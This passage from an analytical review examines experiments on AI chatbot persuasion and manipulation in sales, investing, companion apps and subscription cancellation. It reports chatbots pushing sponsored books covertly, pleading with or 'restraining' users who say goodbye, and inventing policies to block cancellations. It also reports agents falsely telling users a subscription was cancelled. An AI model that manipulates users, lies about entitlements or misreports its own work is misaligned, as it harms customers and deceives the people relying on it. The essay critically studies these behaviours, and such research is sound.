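Nobody knows the right weights for steps, inputs and prompts, and the choice can change whether signing up or cancelling counts as harder. Awakan and colleagues give an example in which signing up takes 3 steps, 4 inputs and 1 prompt, while cancelling takes 6 steps, no inputs and 3 prompts. With weights of 1 per step, 1.5 per input and 2 per prompt, cancelling is harder, by 12 to 11. If the weight per input is 2, signing up is harder, by 13 to 12. They prove that cancelling is no harder than signing up under every set of weights only if it has no more steps, no more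 inputs and no more prompts.

The aim is to give regulators a test of whether cancelling is as simple as signing up. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring this in 2024 but didn't define "as simple as". A court struck the rule down in 2025 on procedural grounds, and the commission has since started work on a new one. If two cancellation processes ask for the same number of inputs, one with six steps and three prompts is harder than one with three steps and one prompt, however steps and prompts are weighted. Ten clicks can't be ranked against a phone call in this way. The same reasoning is useful for comparing levels of graded pressure, which has no natural unit.

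Researchers could give everyone the same paid plan, randomly assign them to an easier or harder cancellation process, and count how many are still paying after several months. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of making cancellation harder, but not how many people wanted the plan. To measure that, researchers would need a third group whose plan ended unless they renewed it.

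Suppose 60 out of 100 people are still paying when the plan continues by default, but only 20 out of 100 renew when it ends by default. If people who fail to act just get the default, between 20 and 60 out of 100 want the plan. The researchers could narrow this range by requiring people to choose between keeping and cancelling, with neither option preselected, much as Salvi and colleagues let people choose a second time between the book and the dollar.

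## Increasing the pressure in a conversation with an AI

Luguri and Strahilevitz increased the pressure on their participants by adding screens. Researchers who study chatbots usually increase it by rewriting the system prompt, the hidden instructions for how a chatbot should behave. They might instruct one group's chatbot to help people choose a book and another group's to push a particular book. A stronger instruction may make the chatbot apply more pressure, apply a different kind of pressure, or hardly change what it does, so researchers have to check the transcripts.

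### Five ways to promote a book

The nearest equivalent to a graded screen experiment is the bookshop that Salvi and colleagues set up in early 2026. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book for free. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver e-books and paid people the price in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

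A computer randomly labelled one in five of the books that each person saw as "sponsored". The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and people choosing without any steering would pick one about 20 percent of the time. The five groups differed in how the shop promoted these books:

| Group | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
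| Search placement | A search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot listed them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat persuasion | The chatbot also wrote the descriptions, under instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and keep the sponsorship secret | 61.2% |
| Labelled persuasion | The chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
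| Concealed persuasion | The chatbot had to push the book without arousing suspicion | 40.7% |

Each group had about 400 people. The researchers divided the people in the four chat groups evenly among five leading models of the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

### Separating the chat from the sales pitch

The chat placement group helps separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of using a chatbot, which people might trust more than a list of search results. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot that wasn't told to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the medium had little or no effect by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share by another 34.4 points. Comparing only the search engine and the persuasive chatbot would have shown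 a gap of almost 39 points without separating the two effects.

The first comparison is slightly confounded because the search page showed ten books at a time and the chatbot only five. The second is also confounded, because the persuasive chatbot wrote its own descriptions and the other one used the catalogue's. But equally enthusiastic descriptions of all five books would have given readers little reason to favour the sponsored one, so the 34 points must come mostly from the one-sidedness of the descriptions.

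The effect of the "Sponsored" label is less certain. The labelled group chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often than the chat persuasion group, with a margin of error of about 7. Salvi and colleagues correctly say that the label didn't reduce persuasion by a statistically significant amount, but it could have reduced it by as much as 12 points. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, so the researchers couldn't randomly assign people between them. The delay is unlikely to explain a large difference, but it could matter for one this small.

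The concealed group's results show why ranking pressure by the chatbots' instructions can be misleading. Its chatbots had the same goal as those in the chat persuasion group but were also told to be subtle, and they were 20.5 points less effective. They were still about 14 points more effective than chat placement.

### What the chatbots did with their instructions

To measure the delivered pressure, the researchers drew up a list of eleven persuasive strategies and had three language models look for them in every book description. They counted a strategy as present only if all three models agreed. They then compared how the chatbot described sponsored books and other books in the same conversation:

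| Sponsored books compared with the others | Chat persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot linked the book to the reader's tastes | 65 points more often | 33 points more often |
| Chatbot added caveats or warnings | 55 points less often | 38 points less often |
| Chatbot gave a flat, minimal description | 42 points less often | 8 points less often |
| Length of description | 67 words longer | 29 words longer |

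The concealed chatbots put less pressure on people in every row, partly because their instructions told them to keep all descriptions to a similar length. They only partly followed this instruction, since the sponsored descriptions were still 29 words longer. A researcher who relied on the system prompt would have assumed no difference in length.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether the results were weaker because the chatbot applied less pressure. After they adjusted for the eleven strategies, the 20.5-point gap between the two groups shrank to 8.8 points. When they also adjusted for length and writing style, it fell to less than 2 points. This fits the idea that concealment works less well because it forces the chatbot to hold back, but the remaining gap has a margin of error of about 11 points.

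The adjustment also treats the strategies as if the researchers had assigned them at random, but the chatbot chose them in response to each person. Someone who describes their favourite novels in detail gives the chatbot more information to use and may be more open to suggestions. The same problem affects the finding that caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were more strongly associated with success than anything the chatbot said in favour of the sponsored book. Lavish praise was not associated with success, but the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were almost no cases without praise for comparison.

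The same instructions may also produce different amounts of pressure from different models. In the chat persuasion group, 47.6 percent of GPT-5.2's users chose a sponsored book, compared with 67.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's. In the concealed group, the rates ranged from 28.7 percent for DeepSeek v3.2 to 50.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But only about 80 people used each model in each group, so the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 15 points. The experiment shows that all five models can persuade people, but it was too small to establish that they are equally persuasive.

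### Whether people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Later they chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar, and they chose again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

| Group | Said they noticed bias | Kept the book | Change after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
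| Chat placement | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Fewer than a quarter of the people in the chat persuasion group reported any bias, and some of them were probably guessing. In the two placement groups, where the descriptions were neutral, about 11 percent of people reported bias, and those who did were not much better than chance at naming the promoted books. People who reported bias in the chat persuasion group usually named the books the chatbot had favoured correctly. The concealed group reported bias hardly more often than the placement groups.

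The labelled group's answers suggest that the question missed some people who knew the chatbot was promoting books. Only 39.9 percent of the group reported bias, although the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote certain books and had labelled those books on the screen. Some may have overlooked the labels. Others may have noticed them but considered the promotion ordinary advertising rather than bias. If so, some people in the other groups may also have realised that the chatbot was selling them something but not reported it. The experiment is good evidence that most people didn't object to the steering, but weaker evidence that they were unaware of it.

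### A book or a dollar

In each group, between 30 and 39 percent of people kept their book, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot must have really convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with it would have taken the money more often.

That is reasonable, but a dollar is a weak test for a book that costs about seven, because someone could feel lukewarm about a novel and still prefer it to a dollar. An enthusiastic description may also have made the book seem more valuable, in which case the choice reflects the sales pitch as well as the reader's taste.

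The result suggests the effect would persist if people faced something like a payment step. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23 percent of the chat persuasion group chose a sponsored book and kept it instead of taking a dollar, compared with about 7 percent of the search group.

Once people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. That figure understates how often people gave up their book, because most had already taken the dollar and had none to give up. Of the about 152 people in the chat persuasion group who had kept their book, 26, or one in six, exchanged it for the dollar. Five people switched the other way.

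This resembles cancellation in that people reconsider a choice after the pressure has ended, and changing their minds has a financial consequence. It avoids the main weakness of cancellation data, because everyone had to choose again and no one could keep their first choice by doing nothing.

However, subscribers usually cancel because they see a bill or stop using a service, whereas these participants had just learned that researchers had deceived them, and many may have been reacting to that. The share keeping their book also fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement group, where the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade anyone. The drop under chat persuasion was larger, at 5.2 points, but the difference is within the margin of error. So it isn't clear that any of the reversal was regret at having been talked into a book.

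The measure can also miss regret. A reader who resents the steering may still keep a $7 book when the alternative is a dollar, and nobody had yet read enough of their book to be disappointed. Researchers could find out how much of the reversal came from learning about the steering by letting another group choose a second time without being told about it.

### Steering people's investments

In a larger set of experiments from Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Each study used two versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 3 Pro. Under *explicit steering*, the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the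 researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.

The 3,309 people in the finance studies thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. Then they either discussed the decision with a chatbot that favoured one of the funds, or read six cards with analysts' opinions, three praising one fund and three criticising the other. Afterwards they divided the money again, and the platform locked their decision.

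The monetary commitment came next. Participants received an extra bonus (a dollar or a pound in the American and British versions) and could keep it or stake some of it on the strategy they had just locked in. They believed that the platform would replay a period of market history, and that the stake would double if the strategy gained more than 5 percent, halve if it lost more than 5 percent, and otherwise stay the same. They had to take a short quiz on these rules first. The policy and health studies ended with similar offers:

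| Monetary commitment | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: staked some of the bonus | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Public policy: donated some of the bonus | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Health: gave up some of the bonus for a supplement trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

In finance, explicit steering raised the share of people who staked money by 10.3 percentage points compared with the cards, and non-explicit steering raised it by 7.9, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. Akbulut and colleagues report the effect of explicit steering as an odds ratio of 1.52, but the share of people staking money was only 1.2 times as high. The two kinds of steering did not clearly differ in effect, and neither detectably affected staking money in the other two domains.

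The chatbots changed people's stated preferences about three times as much as their use of the bonus money. Among those who had initially preferred the other fund, 65 percent switched after explicit steering, 62 percent after non-explicit steering and 35 percent after reading the cards. An experiment that measured only stated preferences would have missed the smaller effect on the bonus.

### What the finance result measures

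The bonus measure doesn't record whether people followed the chatbot's advice, so it is hard to say how much of the 10 points is due to steering. Someone who ignored a pitch for the risky fund, stayed with the steady one and then staked the bonus on it still counts towards the 62.3 percent. People were more willing to back their own strategy after a conversation, but that could mean only that they felt more confident about it.

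Staking the bonus wasn't clearly a mistake, either. Someone who thinks a large gain and a large loss are equally likely should expect to come out ahead, since each dollar staked can gain a dollar but lose only 50 cents. A rise in the number of people who take this bet therefore differs from a rise in the number who buy a plan they don't want.

The control group adds to the uncertainty because its cards differed from the chatbot in medium as well as content. People in the chat groups could ask questions, spent at least five turns on the topic and got replies to their own concerns. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have let people engage more deeply with the technical details. If so, a balanced chatbot might have raised the share of people staking money just as much. The study had no such group, so it can't separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the content,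 the way chat placement did in the bookshop.

The health studies show how much a chatbot's apparent persuasiveness can depend on the cards it is compared with. The cards contained what looked like other users' reviews of a supplement, and they were unusually persuasive. Of the people who were already neutral or leaning towards the favoured supplement, 58 percent moved strongly further towards it after reading the cards, compared with 50 percent after talking to the chatbot under non-explicit steering. The same chatbot might have looked persuasive if the cards had been weaker.

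Comparing the two chatbots with each other avoids this problem, since both groups had a conversation. In finance, the share of participants who staked money was 2.4 percentage points higher with the manipulative instructions, with a margin of error of 4 points, so the instructions may have had a small effect or none.

### Why more manipulation didn't mean more success

To check whether the chatbots followed their instructions, the researchers had another language model search the transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They did this only for the public policy conversations, where they had tested the model's accuracy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Despite this difference, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all four policy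 outcomes: two measures of changed opinions, petition signing and donations.

One reason may be that the groups' experiences differed less than their instructions did. Suppose each conversation has five replies and cues are spread evenly among them. Then about 84 percent of people under explicit steering would see at least one cue (1 − 0.697⁵), and so would 37 percent of people under non-explicit steering (1 − 0.912⁵). If seeing a cue persuaded an extra 10 percent of people, the groups would differ by less than 5 points. The margin of error for petition signing was about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

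The cues may also have put some people off. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the chatbot when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it cast doubt on other sources of information or blamed an outside group. As with the bookshop's strategies, these are only correlations. For example, a chatbot may appeal to guilt only after someone has refused.

Third, the list may leave out some of the tactics that work. In the bookshop, success was most strongly associated with faint praise and caveats for the alternatives. Neither is among DeepMind's eight cues, and a chatbot can use both without frightening anyone or making them feel guilty. Counting cues would then miss much of the pressure a chatbot applies.

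The counts are also imprecise. The language model matched experts' judgments on 95 percent of clear examples, but it matched human raters on only 57 percent of a harder set full of borderline cases. Such mistakes make any link between cues and outcomes harder to find.

### When a hidden goal is enough

A smaller study also found that adding manipulative tactics to a chatbot's instructions made little difference. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate four options in each of three imagined situations, discuss them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and rate them again. Some people considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. In each situation, one option was good and three were harmful. The harmful purchases included one with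 a low initial price and recurring fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget, much like an unwanted subscription.

The researchers gave the chatbot one of three sets of instructions, and counted how often people switched to a harmful option:

| Chatbot's instructions | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Pursue a hidden, harmful goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
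| Pursue the same goal, with a list of manipulation strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8 percent instead of 28.3 for the helpful chatbot and 62.3 instead of 61.4 for the one with only a hidden goal. The pattern is the same with either set of figures.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm. But even without the list, they offered the chatbot 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, and asked it to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses. The list may have added little because the chatbot was already trying hard to manipulate people.

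The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Judging from the published percentages, about 38 people discussed purchases with each manipulative chatbot, and each person made three decisions. The margin of error on the difference between the two chatbots is at least 13 percentage points.

The chatbot had the list but didn't use all of it. When people were considering purchases, it tried to make them feel good in 30 percent of its replies and used guilt, which was also on the list, in only 2 percent. A researcher studying guilt would have learned very little from this group.

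The list may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the purchase scenarios, 13 percent of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the chatbot had only the goal, compared with 29 percent when it also had the strategies. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it resembles the backlash against Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens, except that those screens also got more people to accept.

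### Comparing chatbots with subscription screens

Whether chatbots seem more powerful than dark patterns when we compare the bookshop with the first subscription experiment depends on whether we use differences or ratios. The persuasive chatbot beat the search engine by 39 percentage points, while the aggressive screens beat a plain offer by 31, so the chatbot seems stronger. But the chatbot multiplied the rate by 2.7 and the screens by 3.7, so the screens seem stronger by that measure.

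Neither comparison is fair, because the choices were too different. The readers had come to choose a free book and had to take one. They gave up little by switching from one well-rated novel to another, and a fifth of them would have ended up with a sponsored book even if they had chosen at random. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants hadn't asked for a data protection plan, could refuse it, and expected to be billed for it. A person who lets a chatbot choose their next novel might still refuse to let it sign them up for a monthly bill, so the 61.2 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many people a chatbot could get to accept an unwanted subscription.

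For similar reasons, we can't conclude that people regret AI persuasion less by comparing the one in six people who gave up their book with a subscription's cancellation rate. The bookshop study compared persuasion with neutral descriptions, while the finance studies compared it with cards that were already one-sided, so their respective results of 34 and 10 points don't show that selling books is easier than influencing investments.

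In the supplement trial, the closest of these studies to a subscription offer, explicit steering raised the share of people who gave up money by 1.3 points, with a margin of error of 2.6. This doesn't show that chatbots are bad at selling subscriptions, since the cards were persuasive and participants found the chatbot repetitive and unhelpful on health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model's conversation about health duller. To compare a chatbot with a dark pattern, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the same paid offer either in a conversation or on a screen.

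## The four tactics when a chatbot uses them

A chatbot can shame or nag people with words alone. To obstruct them or preselect an option, it also needs control over something outside the conversation, such as the cancellation process or the order. None of the four tactics needs a fixed layout, but experiments with people cover only some of them:

| Tactic | On a screen | In a conversation | What it requires | Evidence with people |
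|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmshaming | The refusal button carries an embarrassing sentence | The chatbot makes refusing sound foolish or unkind | Words | Partly tested: similar pleas made people stay longer in a chat |
| Nagging | The same prompt comes back | The chatbot asks again in new words | Words and a record of the refusal | Reasoned only |
| Obstruction | A missing button, extra pages, a countdown | Delay, deflection, ignoring a refusal, inventing a rule | Control of the way out | Partly tested: pretended restraint made people stay longer |
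| Preselection | A box is already ticked | The chatbot assumes a yes and acts unless the person objects | Power to place the order | Reasoned only |

### What changes without a screen

On a screen, confirmshaming makes people click an embarrassing sentence to refuse an offer. In a chat, people write their own refusal, so the chatbot can only try to make them feel bad about refusing before or after they do it. This is probably less embarrassing, but the chatbot can tailor the reproach to the person. For example, a chatbot selling online backup might warn someone who has mentioned a new baby that the baby's pictures are at risk. A chat window with ready-made replies could reproduce the screen version if the only ready-made refusal is a shaming one.

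A pop-up repeats the same request, while a chatbot can rephrase it, respond to the person's reason for refusing, or wait for a better moment. This makes a chatbot's nagging harder to count. For example, if a person refuses a plan because it is too expensive and the chatbot mentions a cheaper one, the second request is arguably a new offer. Kugler and colleagues showed that nagging works on privacy settings, but they tested repeated on-screen prompts, not a chatbot.

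Obstruction by a chatbot can be as simple as changing the subject when someone asks to cancel. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a milder form called interaction padding, in which wordy answers and needless follow-up questions prolong a conversation. These tactics become real obstruction when the chatbot is the only way to cancel, because anyone who gives up on the conversation stays subscribed. If there is also a cancellation page, the person can close the chat and cancel there.

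Preselection depends even more on what the chatbot can do. Suppose it writes, "I've added backup to your order. Let me know if you'd rather not." If it has placed the order, a person who doesn't reply pays $8 a month, just as they would with a pre-ticked box. If it can't place orders, the person still has to agree later, and the message is only a presumptuous suggestion. An assumed yes may also be easier to miss than a ticked box, because the message scrolls out of sight while the box stays on the page until the customer submits it.

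A default can help people as well as harm them. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested this with AI agents that make bookings on a website for a simulated user. When the user didn't want an optional extra, the agents bought it in 11.3 percent of bookings if the site had preselected it, and in none if the box was empty. When the user did want the extra, preselecting it cut the share of bookings that left it out from 40 to 22 percent. An experiment on preselection in conversation would need to count both unwanted extras bought and wanted extras missed.

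### Saying goodbye to a companion app

The most detailed experiment on emotional pressure from a chatbot concerns people leaving a chat rather than refusing a purchase. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Most of these apps earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising when people use them more. When a user says goodbye, the app has a chance to intervene. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

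To find out how apps respond, the researchers collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a prepared farewell, such as a remark about logging off. Two of the authors read the replies:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
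| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average for five apps. It excludes a sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which the researchers tested as a contrast. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31 percent. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. Real users may say goodbye after much longer conversations, and the apps might then respond differently.

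The most common tactic, suggesting that the person was leaving too soon, appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. Only 3 percent ignored the goodbye altogether, which is the closest equivalent to a screen with no "Decline" button.

### Six replies to the same goodbye

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 Americans. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, sent it one of three farewells of their choice, and received a randomly assigned reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them a bonus for the extra time but didn't mention it beforehand, so participants had no reason to expect more money for staying.

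| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100, separate study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: a friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit: surprise that the person is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: a plea to stay, because the chatbot exists only for this person | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
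| Pressure to respond: a complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out: a promise of "one more thing" before the person goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: a pretended grab of the person's arm and a refusal to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The promise of one more thing clearly beat the others, adding 82 seconds, with a margin of error of about 16. The paper reports that manipulation raised engagement, measured in messages, by up to 14 times. That figure is large because the control group sent almost no messages, and the actual increase was about three and a half messages.

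The control reply also closed the conversation, while most of the others gave people something to answer, and this difference has little to do with manipulation. Even a harmless question, such as whether they would like to talk about films next time, might have kept people for a few more seconds. De Freitas and colleagues would have needed a group that got such a question to separate the effect of manipulation from that of an ordinary invitation to reply.

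Emotional neglect is the closest to confirmshaming, because it makes leaving seem unkind, and premature exit is a gentler version. Restraint imitates obstruction, but people could still leave by clicking an "End Conversation" button and confirming that they were sure, as the control group also had to do. The promise of one more thing delays people by making them curious, which none of the four tactics does. No condition tested preselection, and the experiment didn't isolate nagging, because it randomised only one reply. The chatbot kept pleading in some conversations, but that depended partly on what the person wrote.

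### Guilt, anger and curiosity

People rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt just after the chatbot's reply. De Freitas and colleagues then estimated how much of the extra engagement each feeling explained. Enjoyment explained none of it, and neither did guilt, even when the chatbot pleaded with people to stay. Anger was associated with more messages and more words under all five tactics, but not with more time. Curiosity was associated with increases in all three measures when the chatbot promised one more thing.

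These are only correlations, since the researchers randomised the replies, not the feelings. People also rated their feelings after they had left, when those who had stayed to hear more might well have remembered being curious. The lack of guilt may not apply to real companion apps, because a person who has known a chatbot for 15 minutes has less reason to feel guilty about leaving than one who has confided in it for a year.

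In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, so the tactic doesn't need a long acquaintance. But a ten-minute difference is too small to show how the tactic would work in a long relationship.

### Why time and messages are not sales

These experiments measured time, messages and words, and nobody spent any money. The choice of outcomes affects more than the size of the effects, because a person who argues with the chatbot counts as engaged. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75 percent of them the person repeated that they were leaving. When the chatbot pretended to grab the user, a third of those who wrote back reacted negatively, and one asked whether it was threatening them. A sales experiment would count such people as refusals, so a tactic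 could raise engagement and lower sales at the same time.

Over 40 percent of the people in these conversations replied politely, and some comforted the chatbot or suggested talking later. Politeness might also make people listen to a sales pitch for longer, but writing a kind reply is a much smaller burden than paying a monthly bill.

The last column of the table comes from 1,137 other people, who each read one of the replies and imagined that they had received it. The pleading and the pretended grab made them much more likely to want to stop using the app. The promise of one more thing did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than the control reply. The promise resembles Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild screens, which changed behaviour without causing much annoyance. But the control reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put people off too and so hidden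 a small backlash against the promise.

Companies can follow real users for much longer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes tests on Chai in which a second model scored the chatbot's possible replies. When the scoring favoured replies likely to keep the conversation going, 12 percent more new users were still active after 30 days than without any scoring. When it also favoured replies that users were unlikely to ask the chatbot to redo, the increase was 30 percent. The tests again measured use rather than payment, and some of the gain may have come from better replies. Still, a company that trains a chatbot this way could end up with one that responds manipulatively when users say goodbye, even if no designer chose that behaviour.

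### Noticing a tactic and resisting it

Poonsiriwong and colleagues placed their tactics within useful conversations. They asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They instructed the chatbot to use one of five tactics at each of ten fixed points, and participants made a choice after each one. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and a second in a single plain sentence, although the second was cheaper and had better ratings.

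A computer assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no help, and the others had AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog next to the chat. The dog explained the tactics beforehand to two of these groups, and for the other two it barked and showed a warning whenever a separate model detected a tactic. Everyone could flag messages they found manipulative.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's suggestion | Flagged the tactic |
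|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Explanation beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Explanation and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Timely warnings reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. The other three reductions were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Requiring a written answer didn't seem to help, though with 30 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

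No group had a chatbot without the tactics, so the 71.7 percent does not measure their effect. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the worse hotel. The warnings may also have made people wary of suggestions in general, since the software raised about four false alarms per person.

The paper concludes that noticing a tactic and resisting it are different things, because the warnings changed choices without increasing flags. But someone who has just seen a cartoon dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it as well. Better evidence comes from a rating after the tasks, in which people who had received timely warnings reported no more manipulation than the group without help. The figures for each tactic also suggest a gap:

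| Tactic | Followed the suggestion | Flagged the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Claiming human experiences | 73.3% | 14.0% |
| Slipping in an unrequested topic | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| Harmful advice | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Favouring one brand | 29.3% | about 7% |

These figures combine all five groups, and the last flagging rate is derived from the overall average. People flagged claims of human experience most often but still followed nearly three quarters of the accompanying suggestions. We can't conclude from these figures that flattery is the strongest tactic, because each tactic came with different suggestions. Favouring a brand also led to a choice between two named options, while the other tactics led to a suggestion that people could accept or decline. Harmful advice always came last, and 18 percent of the choices at that stage went unanswered and were counted as refusals.

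To check that the planned tactics appeared, the two lead authors read 150 of the chatbot's messages without knowing which were supposed to contain a tactic. Each author found a tactic in 45 of the 51 messages that were meant to have one, and they agreed on 40. Each also found a tactic in only 2 of the 99 neutral messages. The chatbot therefore kept close to the plan, but perhaps one in eight planned tactics never reached the participant in a recognisable form.

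### Tests of what models write

Poonsiriwong and colleagues took their five tactics from *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which sent 660 prompts to 14 models and used other models to judge whether each reply contained a dark pattern. On average, 48 percent did, and the rates ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. In one prompt, a lonely person asks for a friend to talk to, and a reply that offers friendship can count as an attempt to retain the user.

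DarkBench measures what models write, not what people do after reading it. Flattery and agreement at the expense of truth appeared in only 13 percent of replies, the lowest rate of its six categories, but people in the AI Watchdog experiment followed most of the suggestions that came with flattery. How often a model uses a tactic doesn't show how much the tactic affects people, so researchers need to measure both. DarkBench also doesn't cover the four subscription tactics, though Kran and colleagues suggest that confirmshaming may appear in models built to sell subscriptions, and nagging in apps that send notifications.

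Companies have since replaced all 14 models. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 newer ones against nine rules, such as not flattering users and not using "engagement hooks" to prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Promising one more thing after the user says goodbye would break the rule on hooks. The test uses 969 opening messages that people wrote to ChatGPT or that models adapted from real messages. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, broke the rules in 13.8 percent of checks, compared with 67.3 percent for Grok-3, released 19 months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6 percent, and the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in around 60 percent.

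The researchers chose messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule, so these rates are also higher than in everyday use. But they may be too low for a sales chatbot, because nobody had instructed the models to sell anything. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, changing the instructions was enough to turn a neutral assistant into a persuasive one.

### Chatbots that sell or defend subscriptions

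Few experiments appear to have had a chatbot sell people a subscription or talk them out of cancelling one. Akbulut and colleagues' supplement trial resembles a sale but had no recurring bill. The closest studies of cancellation use software in place of the customer.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of 18 models as customer service agents in eight fields, including subscription cancellation. The researchers first ask each model a neutral question about what a customer is entitled to. They keep only the cases it answers correctly, so a later false claim is unlikely to be an honest mistake. The model then deals with a simulated customer under instructions that give it a business reason to withhold the entitlement.

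Across all eight fields, the models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases. When the researchers told them to deny the entitlement and make up an explanation, the rate rose to 69 percent. GPT-5.5 made no false claims under either set of instructions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of cases when given only the business reason. The models clearly behaved differently under identical instructions, which the bookshop experiment was too small to test.

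In the subscription cases, 95 percent of the false claims included an invented policy and 90 percent included coercion. These claims obstruct customers through words alone, and they should be easier to identify in a transcript than shaming, because a researcher can compare them with the written policy. It is not known how often they would stop real customers. Among the models that lied most, false claims based on a business reason succeeded 18 percent of the time with distrustful customers and 58 percent with trusting ones, but the researchers had programmed the trusting customers to check less.

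Liu reversed the roles and had 17 open-weight models cancel subscriptions for a user on a scripted website that tried to keep the customer. The site used confirmshaming, a discount, an offer to pause the subscription, and an exit survey. When the user ruled out such offers in advance, the models accepted none in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, they accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three small models accounted for nearly all of these. Those models apparently didn't treat "please cancel" as a refusal of a discount or pause.

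Across both versions, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of them the agent told the user it had cancelled the subscription. Subscribers in the newspaper experiment who kept paying through inertia could have noticed that they still had a subscription to cancel, but a user who receives a false confirmation has no reason to check until the next charge appears.

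## A worked design for a chatbot that sells a subscription

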